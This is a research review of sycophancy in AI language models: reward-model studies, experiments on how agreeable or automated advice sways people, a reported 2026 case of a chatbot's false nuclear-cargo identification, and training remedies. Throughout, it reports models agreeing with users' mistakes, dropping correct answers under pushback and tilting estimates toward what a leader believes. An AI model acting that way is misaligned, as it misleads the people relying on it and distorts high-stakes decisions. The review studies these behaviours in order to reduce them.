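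Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Answers that endorsed the mistake received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where rewards favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

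Their mathematics also shows that the effect nearly disappears when a model is already sure of its answer. With β at 5, a model that originally agreed with a mistake 1% of the time would agree with it less than 3% of the time. A model evenly split between two answers can shift much more, and questions about an enemy's intentions often leave room for doubt.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the tilt toward agreement is strongest when the people who ask the questions also rate the answers, because they may hold the mistaken belief themselves. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button does let users rate the answers to their own questions.

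### Other sources of agreement

Human ratings may explain less than this account implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three sets of human ratings. In Anthropic's data, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, and the rest were ties. In a set from raters in five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of 1,404 requests for personal advice, the answers people preferred offered more emotional validation but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

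A weak preference can still matter, since a split of 55 to 45 was enough in the calculation above. The preference also depends on who does the rating. When users made false moral claims, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4 percentage point advantage on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between models, but a slight disadvantage in the five-country data.

Many developers now use AI models for some of the grading, which can introduce the same problem even when no human grader is being flattered. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small model, some on rules favouring one of 20 such values and others on rules favouring its opposite. By the end of training, the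 first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The gap was small but had grown throughout training. The researchers picked the values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, so the study does not show how common the problem is.

Models show some deference before any of this training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of development. Base models already shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and shifted further for a professor than for a stranger with a record of mistakes. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues similarly found that large models agreed with users' opinions before preference training, which neither added to the tendency nor removed it.

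Backing down in conversation, by contrast, comes mainly from later training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with later training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. But preference training was not always responsible. In one model family, the problem was worst after training on example answers, and preference training reduced it.

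Treating a professor's opinion as evidence is often sensible, and a leader's opinion may be good evidence too. But if a model mixes the leader's opinion into its estimate, the leader may count that opinion twice.

### What the pull does to an estimate

A simple formula illustrates the effect, though no real chatbot works exactly this way. An adviser must report a probability r that an attack is coming, and its honest estimate is q. Its penalty has two parts, which are added together. The first is the squared error of its report, counting the truth as 1 if the attack comes and 0 if it does not. The second is w times the squared distance between its report and the leader's belief b.

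The adviser does not know whether the attack will come, so it expects the first penalty to be q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r². This equals (r − q)² plus q(1 − q), and the report cannot affect the second term. The adviser therefore chooses r to minimise (r − q)² + w(r − b)². Setting the derivative to zero gives (r − q) + w(r − b) = 0, and so:

r = (q + wb) / (1 + w)

If the evidence supports 20%, the leader believes 70%, and w is 1, the adviser reports 45%. A calmer leader who believed 10% would hear 15% from the same adviser on the same evidence.

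The difference can change a decision. A leader who acts at 25% or higher would wait if given the honest estimate of 20% but act if given a report of 45%. If the leader's own estimate is 70%, even a weight of one-ninth raises the report to 25%.

Unlike the adviser that always says "attack", this one still passes on some information. If new evidence lowered its honest estimate from 20% to 10%, its report would fall from 45% to 40%. A leader who knew that w was 1 could undo the distortion by doubling 45 and subtracting 70 to get 20. In practice the leader does not know w, and might mistake 45% for a frank second opinion because it is well below 70%.

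In the formula, the pull grows as the leader's belief moves away from the evidence. In the models that Yao and colleagues tested, however, a user's suggestion shifted the log odds by roughly similar amounts whether the model had been sure or unsure. As a result, models changed their answers much more often when they had been unsure.

### Where models stood in late 2026

Some models had become much less sycophantic by late 2026, but models still varied widely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 3,298 messages in which an invented user made a false, contested or unverifiable claim. They counted how often each model failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. Failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of Anthropic's Claude models close to zero.

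The models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who gave little sign of welcoming disagreement, and 14.0% of the time with users who seemed open to it. A leader who has already decided what the enemy is doing may well write like the first group. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the average rate by 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. On average, it was just as large when the stakes were high. An assistant that remembers a leader's views might therefore need to set them aside when it assesses a threat.

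These were artificial users, so the rates do not show how often models flatter people in ordinary use. The developers have also since released newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5. In its system card, the report on testing and safety published with the model, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. That compares two of Anthropic's own models, so it does not show how Sonnet 5 would do against OpenAI's or Google's.

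Progress over a longer period is hard to measure because the tests keep changing. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it. That figure cannot be compared directly with the rates near zero in 2026, but the later rates suggest that developers can remove most of this behaviour, at least from short exchanges like those in the tests.

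### More rounds, more chances to give in

Sycophancy may be harder to avoid in longer exchanges. Models increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps. The software around the model, known as scaffolding, passes results and comments back for it to revise its work. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) tested whether such extra rounds increase sycophancy. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. In one version of the test, a user then claimed the opposite of whatever the model had answered. The models reversed between 15.5% and 34% of their judgments, and their average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. When they were only asked "Are you sure?" and invited to reconsider, they reversed 4% to 11%.

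The experiment provides weaker evidence than the paper's title implies. Jittham imitated an agent's feedback with follow-up messages, the models had no tools, and all six models were old by 2026. Average accuracy also fell, to about 57%, when the models listed reasons for and against their own answers with no user opinion to agree with. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from reconsidering a hard question rather than from agreeing with the user.

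The published figures also conflict. Jittham reports that models under pressure abandoned a correct answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%. That should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, twice the reported fall. The main result is that the models called reviews truthful 12.8 points more often, but the figures for each model average only 11.2. This increase is also a poor measure of sycophancy, because a model can call more reviews truthful without agreeing with the user.

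The direction of the result is still believable, because Yao and colleagues found something similar with a different method. When a user suggested a wrong answer with the question, most models with later training adopted it on 12% to 52% of the questions they could otherwise get right. When the user suggested it after the model had answered, the range was 61% to 100%. If an aide keeps returning a model's draft assessment with the comment "I think this is an attack", the model may eventually produce a draft that supports that view.

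### One word for several behaviours

Some researchers doubt that all these studies measure the same thing. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found five different methods in the literature:

- giving the model a description of the user
- asking "Are you sure?"
- planting misleading keywords in a question
- pairing an image with misleading text
- having another language model grade the answers

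One review of research on sycophancy notes that the word means flattery intended to win approval, yet none of the studies it covered asked people whether the answers seemed flattering. A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" might just be unstable. Where no human has judged the answers, the review favors a term such as "agreeableness bias".

One reply is to define sycophancy more carefully. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer sycophantic only if the user has expressed a view, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer less sound, for example by leaving out a needed correction. Politeness and sympathy alone do not count. Three people applied this test to 48 items. Their agreement on the final label was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is encouraging for a small pilot. They agreed least,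 at 0.46, on whether the user had expressed a view.

Batzner and colleagues are right that rates from different kinds of test cannot be compared, and Yao and colleagues' finding of separate origins supports this. The demand by Batzner and colleagues for human judges matters less for advice in a crisis, because an adviser that reports 45% to a frightened leader and 15% to a calm one on the same evidence is misleading at least one of them, whether or not either feels flattered.

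Human judgments are still useful for finding out which flattery people notice. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people answers to someone describing a conflict at work or in private life. The answers ranged from critical to gushing, and people's sycophancy ratings broadly followed the intended order. Trust rose and then fell as the answers became more flattering. Gushing praise may therefore put a leader on guard, while milder agreement could make the adviser seem more trustworthy.

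## Experiments on people who receive agreeable or automated advice

A sycophantic answer does harm only if it changes what someone believes or does. Researchers have tested for such changes in thousands of people, mostly members of the public making judgments about number puzzles, quarrels, money or pictures of aircraft. Agreeable chatbots made people more confident in wrong guesses in one experiment, but moved them away from their first opinions in another.

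### A number puzzle with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory of sycophantic sources on 557 people, using a version of Wason's number puzzle. Everyone began with the sequence 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the hidden rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. A chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then supplied the sequence for the next round. The rule in this version was that all three numbers must be even.

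The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions to create five versions. The first chose sequences that fit the participant's guess, the second chose sequences that did not fit it, and the third used a fixed list of random even numbers. The fourth was instructed to praise the participant, and the fifth ran the game with its default behavior. All the sequences followed the true rule.

Suppose a participant guesses "even numbers rising by two" and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. The true rule allows any three even numbers from 2 to 20, which makes 1,000 sequences, and only eight of them rise by two. If the chatbot drew at random from the sequences that fit the real rule, it would have a one in eight chance of offering 8-10-12 if the participant's guess were right, and a one in 1,000 chance if any even numbers were allowed. That is a likelihood ratio of 125, and the participant would be right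 to feel surer. But a chatbot that picks examples to fit the guess would offer something like 8-10-12 in either case, so the ratio is 1.

Only 5.9% of people using the default chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences. The default chatbot's users became 5.4 points more confident on average, while confidence in the random group fell by 56.8 points. Most of the random group still failed to find the rule, but they had largely stopped believing their wrong guesses. People using the chatbot that praised them did no worse than those using the default one, with 11.8% finding the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples hurt performance more than flattery did.

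Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. People found the rule 14.1% of the time when they saw sequences that broke their guess and 8.4% of the time when they saw confirming ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. About 16% of the random group left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. That could exaggerate the fall in confidence, but it can hardly account for a 62-point gap.

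Participants were paid $1.10, had no other source to consult, and spent a median of about five minutes on the study. A leader has more sources and far more reason to check. But the same problem exists in a crisis, because "the enemy is preparing to attack" is a narrower explanation than "the enemy is preparing for war", which it may be doing because it expects to be attacked. Full fuel depots and cancelled leave fit both explanations. An aide who asks a model for signs of an attack will get examples like these, whereas a report on everything that happened at the enemy's bases that week might include events that fit neither.

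### Surer of being right in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When users of an online forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where outside readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. The effects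 were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% to 62% and 21% to 28% respectively.

Participants also preferred the adviser that agreed with them. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use it again, and many called it "objective" or "fair". Some participants believed a person had written the reply, and others believed an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but its agreement influenced them just as much. Labeling an assessment as AI-written may therefore do little to protect a leader from being swayed by its agreement.

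The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In a nuclear crisis, such replies might leave out the opponent's view, including the possibility that the opponent is arming out of fear.

These experiments had no group without advice and no neutral chatbot, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who became surer may have been right. The results apply better to a leader asking whether an ultimatum or an alert was justified than to one estimating the chance of an attack.

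### A slanted chatbot that moderated opinions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 249 researchers to predict whether talking to a chatbot would push people further in the direction they already favoured. About 82% expected that it would, but in the experiment it did the opposite.

The 1,510 participants, all American adults, each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or how to revise a probability after new information. They first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide without help, talk for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

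Although 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, the gap between the choices of people who leaned opposite ways was 0.22 standard deviations smaller with the chatbot than without it. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not push people significantly further apart than having no chat. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

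People usually know their own reasons already, so they may learn more from the 38% of considerations on the other side. But in the number puzzle, the confirming chatbot gave no contrary examples. It therefore matters whether the model's answer includes contrary evidence that a leader has not yet heard.

Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot could also provide useful information, such as how to work out a tax bill. A model seldom has information about what a foreign government intends, so it would be less able to correct a leader. People who used the chatbot became more confident, including in decisions that depended on their own preferences, where nobody could check whether they had chosen better.

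Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to conflict with what Cheng and colleagues found about users' preferences. But Cheng and colleagues compared approval with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary agreeableness with a higher level of it. People may like a moderate amount of agreeableness best, which would fit Yu and Rau's results on trust.

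Agreement may also affect whom people turn to for advice. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. On a seven-point scale, people's preference for consulting friends and family over AI was 0.37 points weaker with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The difference was linked to feeling understood, not to feeling more certain. The effect was small, but a leader who shifted toward AI in the same way would hear less from colleagues who might object.

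### Identifying aircraft with a machine's help

Studies of automation bias usually test how people respond when a machine contradicts them. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seconds to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

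People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. A leader who uses chatbots every day but has never studied their errors might belong to the middle group, which relied on AI too much. The finding for the most knowledgeable and experienced group is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the survey's test questions about AI correctly.

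In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

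Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill at the task is another possible reason. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a rough measure of skill. The groups also took the survey at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later.

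The cadets changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they read that it was still being tested (4.6%). Whether the adviser was human or an AI made almost no difference. Trained users may therefore adjust their trust sensibly if someone tells them how reliable a system is.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice, but this percentage may be a poor measure of distrust. It is based on roughly the number of trials that showed an easier aircraft with AI advice of any kind, so it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

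Rejecting a machine's correct answer can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. The crew thought they were under threat, so their error may have reflected confirmation bias as much as distrust of machines.

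### A false warning of a nuclear strike

For an undergraduate thesis, a student asked 113 people to judge five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with less than two minutes per crisis. For each crisis, they saw 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk estimate, supposedly from an AI that had analysed the same indicators.

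After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched one, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI make one glaring mistake in an earlier crisis.

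The groups averaged 38 people, so the difference amounts to about eight people. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same warning from a human adviser, so the experiment cannot separate trust in machines from trust in any adviser with a good record.

Four correct forecasts are some reason to believe a fifth. But the AI had only the indicators that participants could also see, so its warning was a second reading of the same evidence. A real operator might have seen a system succeed for years, which could make a false warning more persuasive, but the operator would also have far more reason to recheck the indicators.

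The effect of seeing the AI fail is encouraging and fits the historical cases. NORAD's officers had dealt with earlier false alarms, and Petrov knew his system's faults from working on its software. But the thesis tested people only minutes after the failure, so it doesn't show how long their caution would last.

### When the machine agrees

The aircraft experiments measured how often people changed their answers, so they could not detect the harm done when an AI confirms someone's mistake. That person has no reason to change their answer, and the harm would appear as greater confidence or a bolder decision. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists followed an AI more closely when its advice resembled their own earlier mistake. This is better evidence on the point, though the pathologists were counting tumour cells rather than making decisions in a crisis.

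One result from Cheng and colleagues suggests that trust in machines and sycophancy could reinforce each other. In the experiment that varied who participants were told had written the reply, agreement had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. The researchers did not control who saw it as objective, so something else about those people may explain the result. If the link is causal, a leader who believes that computers are impartial would be especially susceptible to the influence of one that agrees with them.

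Selective trust can also make honest advice less informative. Suppose a machine matches the honest adviser from the earlier example, warning of an attack in 90% of cases where one is coming and 10% where none is (a likelihood ratio of 9). A frightened leader accepts every warning but dismisses half of the reassurances. If an attack is coming, the leader becomes convinced of it 95% of the time, 90% from correct warnings and 5% from dismissing false reassurance. If no attack is coming, the leader still becomes convinced of one 55% of the time, 10% from false warnings and 45% from dismissing correct reassurance. An aide who hears that the leader is convinced after consulting the machine should therefore use a likelihood ratio of 95 to 55, or about 1.7.

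Researchers at MIT are studying how sycophancy and reliance interact in economic decisions. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, they distinguish "numerical" sycophancy, which moves the answer towards the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. They plan to vary both and measure the effect on people's decisions, but LaMontagne reports no results yet. The distinction matters because a leader might easily discount praise but fail to notice that an estimate had moved from 20% to 45%.

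### What is known about senior officers and leaders

No published experiment appears to have tested how heads of government or senior officers respond to a model that echoes their own fear of an attack. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) comes closest in its participants, who were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed them about imaginary AI systems that differed in several features at once. The officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, left humans some control and was subject to international oversight.

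Lushenko argues that this contradicts the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. It is weak evidence on that point, because officers who give careful answers about a system on paper can still accept a convenient assessment from one in a crisis. The West Point experiment did measure behaviour, but its participants were about 22 years old and had no reason to fear the aircraft on their screens. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests on mid- and late-career officers.

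Seniority could make leaders better or worse at judging a machine's advice. Experienced commanders have seen equipment fail and have staff who can check a claim. But Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people with high self-confidence were more likely to reject a machine's advice unfairly. Confident leaders may therefore resist misleading advice that contradicts them but be no better protected than anyone else against misleading advice that they already agree with.

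Armed forces are deploying language models without waiting for this research. In March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reported little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how the models affected their users' judgment. A former senior military official told Defense One that the urgency of deploying the models might be the reason.

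## The false report of nuclear cargo on a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The report was wrong because a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the mistake just before the operation and called it off.

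CNN revealed the episode on 18 September 2026. Its story, Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), relied on four unnamed sources.

### What the sources described

All four sources said the military had planned to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, according to the CNN extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One of those two and another source said military planes were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

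Later retellings changed some of these details. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributes the accounts of the boarding party and the planes to all four sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered the error, whereas CNN wrote that officials found it when they "dug deeper" into the analyst's report. It is unclear what made them look again. If it was a routine check rather than a lucky hunch, the same check would probably catch the next error too.

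The analyst worked in special operations, apparently at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) puts the analyst at that command, while Ynet reports only that the information came from there.

The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A defence official later told the Daily Beast that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). No inquiry into the episode appears to have been made public. On 2 October, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarised an opinion article that seems to cite the episode, and still described the account as "independently unverified".

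Four people gave CNN compatible accounts, so something close to this probably happened. But some of them could have heard the story from the same colleague or briefing, so their accounts may not be independent.

### From the manifest to the aircraft

The analyst began by asking a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The wording of the question is not public. Asking what people use the material for would allow a range of answers, while asking whether it could be for a nuclear weapon would often lead to a truthful yes, because many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses. The most useful evidence against a nuclear purpose at this stage would have been the material's ordinary uses and how often ships carry it for them. An innocent-looking manifest would have been weaker evidence, since a smuggler would write one too.

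The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). Combining them can help an analyst, as when a public shipping record explains an obscure phrase in an intercept, but it can also hide which source supports which claim. Suppose the intercept mentioned only a delivery, and the nuclear connection came from a website. Seeing the sources separately would show an officer that the intercept didn't mention nuclear weapons. An officer who saw only the combined conclusion might assume that secret intelligence supported all of it. As with NORAD's screens in 1979, two inputs are separate evidence only if they don't share the same error.

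CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official said the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the risk of error may have been similar with either.

The chatbot's false answer was a hallucination, but its cause is unknown. The model may have invented the identification, misread a technical term or repeated a mistake in something it had retrieved. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, so outsiders cannot judge how understandable the mistake was. A specialist in nuclear equipment could have compared the material's specifications with what a weapons program needs, which would have been a much stronger check than asking the same chatbot again.

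Next, the analyst used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Officers have reason to trust that format if people normally check the contents of a report before putting them in it. Suppose checked reports identify nuclear cargo on 90% of the ships that carry it and wrongly on 1% of the ships that don't. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of 90, so an officer who put the chance of nuclear cargo at 1% should raise that estimate to about 48%. If an unchecked chatbot also identifies 90% of the ships with nuclear cargo but wrongly flags 30% of those without it, its likelihood ratio is only 3, and the officer's estimate should rise to only about 3%. An officer who can't tell the two reports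 apart will give the chatbot's answer far too much weight.

Officials learned that AI had helped produce the report only when they examined it closely, so it apparently carried no clear label. A label might not have made the claim less persuasive, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment were swayed just as much by agreement they attributed to an AI. But with a label, readers would have known to look for the original intercept and the manifest.

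The report then circulated across the military. More people could now object, but each also had a reason to assume that someone else had checked it. According to Schuler's summary of CNN, different organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and there is no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Torres (2026) also retells CNN's story in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel*, adding that sources knew of other hallucinations in intelligence work and thought younger analysts tended to rely on the tools uncritically. That would fit the experiments on automation bias, although nobody has published a count of such errors.

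Officials finally stopped the operation by checking what the report was based on. In 1979, officers could compare NORAD's display with direct sensor feeds within a minute. The officials in 2026 had to trace the source of a finished document, which takes longer, but a cargo ship is also much slower than a missile. Unless the ship was about to reach port, they probably had time to check the report before any aircraft took off.

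It is hard to say how close the episode came to war. Boarding a Chinese ship could have led to a fight with China, as CNN pointed out, but a fight was not inevitable. Brittiney V's newsletter *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in late 2025, seized Chinese-made parts thought to be for Iran's missile program, and let the ship continue.

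### Did the chatbot echo a fear?

The episode may not be a case of a machine confirming what a nervous military already believed. Brittiney V comes close to reading it that way, arguing that words such as "Iran", "China" and "nuclear" in the inputs would tilt a model towards the most dramatic story, and that this is what happened. The mechanism is plausible, but the inputs are not public. Even if the newsletter is right, a model biased towards dramatic stories is not necessarily sycophantic, since it might give the same false answer to an analyst who expected the cargo to be harmless.

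There is no public evidence that the analyst had expressed a belief or a wish, or that the chatbot changed its answer to suit one. In RYAN, Moscow's fear came before the reports, but here, as far as anyone has reported, the alarm about the ship began with the report. The analyst may already have been suspicious, since people often look into ships that worry them, but analysts also check many ships as routine. The chat log would be the best evidence, because it would show whether the analyst or the chatbot mentioned nuclear weapons first.

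Expectations may have mattered more after the chatbot had answered. An officer who saw a 1% chance of nuclear parts on such a ship in peacetime might have seen a 10% chance during a war with Iran. If the officer treated the report as verified, with a likelihood ratio of 90, the estimate would rise to 48% in peacetime and 91% in wartime. The seizure in late 2025 was a real reason to suspect shipments from China, so the higher starting estimate need not be a bias. But it would have made a false report more dangerous, and a reader who found the claim unsurprising would have had less reason to question it.

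Time reported a case in October 2026 in which a leader's own wishes are easier to see. President Trump had asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. His question concerned a hope rather than a fear, and events partly confirmed it. In the ship episode, by contrast, an analyst asked the chatbot questions and commanders received a finished report.

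A partly correct forecast is little evidence that a chatbot does more than tell users what they hope to hear. A model that predicted a warm welcome for every leader who wanted one would be right whenever the welcome was warm. To tell whether the forecast was based on evidence, we would need to know what the chatbot would have told someone who expected Venezuelans to be furious.

### Outdated intelligence at Minab

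Another disaster in the Iran war shows how an error that no chatbot produced can pass through a fast targeting system. An American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people. According to Air Force Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which did not show a school at the site.

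AI's role in the strike is disputed. Targeting software generated hundreds of coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that critics were eager to blame AI in the days after the strike, but that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans.

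Both explanations could be partly right. If one in 1,000 target records wrongly lists a civilian building as military, a force that hits ten targets a day will hit such a building about once every 100 days. A force that hits 1,000 targets a day will hit one about once a day, even if its software makes no mistakes of its own. The faster force also has less time to check each record.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, so the shortage of people able to check targets long predates these AI tools. None of this suggests that a model gave commanders the answers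 they wanted.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy intended to make the US military an "AI-first" force. It covers decision support from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to the leading American models at every classification level. Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers. By June, 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026).

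The argument for adopting AI quickly is that it can speed up battlefield decisions, such as which targets to strike or which forces to move. Officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in case it had to fight China or another opponent that could stay ahead of it. AI can also help American agencies process the huge volume of raw intelligence they collect. If they delay adopting it, a real shipment of nuclear parts might get through because no analyst had time to read the intercept that mentioned it, and no newspaper would report the failure.

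Human analysts also make mistakes, so one false report cannot show that AI has made intelligence worse. A better test would compare how often analysts raise false alarms and miss shipments with and without AI. No such figures appear to be public.

The number of users does make checking more important. If one in 100,000 of GenAI.mil's users circulated a serious false claim in a month, the military would have 15 such claims to catch. One of CNN's sources said AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". That speed could also help with checking, for example if software attached the original intercept and manifest to every claim in a report.

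The strategy therefore does not have to conflict with careful verification, but whether it does depends on which barriers the Pentagon removes. The Pentagon's existing principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable, which is hard to reconcile with a report whose readers had to investigate to learn that a chatbot had identified the cargo. A specialist's review before circulation would have delayed the report, but the review instead took place while armed personnel were preparing to board and planes were in the air.

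## Training a model to report evidence against the leader's view

In the earlier formula, the weight w set how strongly the adviser was pulled towards its leader's belief. Developers who train against sycophancy are in effect trying to reduce w to zero without making the model's own estimate worse. They have had considerable success on exam questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. Nobody appears to have published a test of the harder case, in which a frightened leader asks about an enemy's plans.

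### Changing which answers win

Preference training can teach a model to agree with users when raters choose agreeable answers. Developers can counter this by dropping pairs in which a rater preferred a flattering mistake, or by adding pairs in which a correction is preferred. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested a version that needs no raters. They asked a model each question twice, once plainly and once with a user favouring a wrong answer, and treated the answer to the plain question as the better of the two.

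Training on these pairs had inconsistent results. It raised the rate at which the small model Gemma 2 2B resisted wrong suggestions from 48.9% to 72.0%, but lowered the rate for the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash from 86.0% to 73.0%.

Shapira and colleagues, who calculated how preference training amplifies agreement, also derived the smallest correction that would stop the amplification. The corrected model stays as close as possible to the one ordinary preference training produces, but it cannot be more sycophantic than the model was before that training. The correction does not remove the deference that base models already show.

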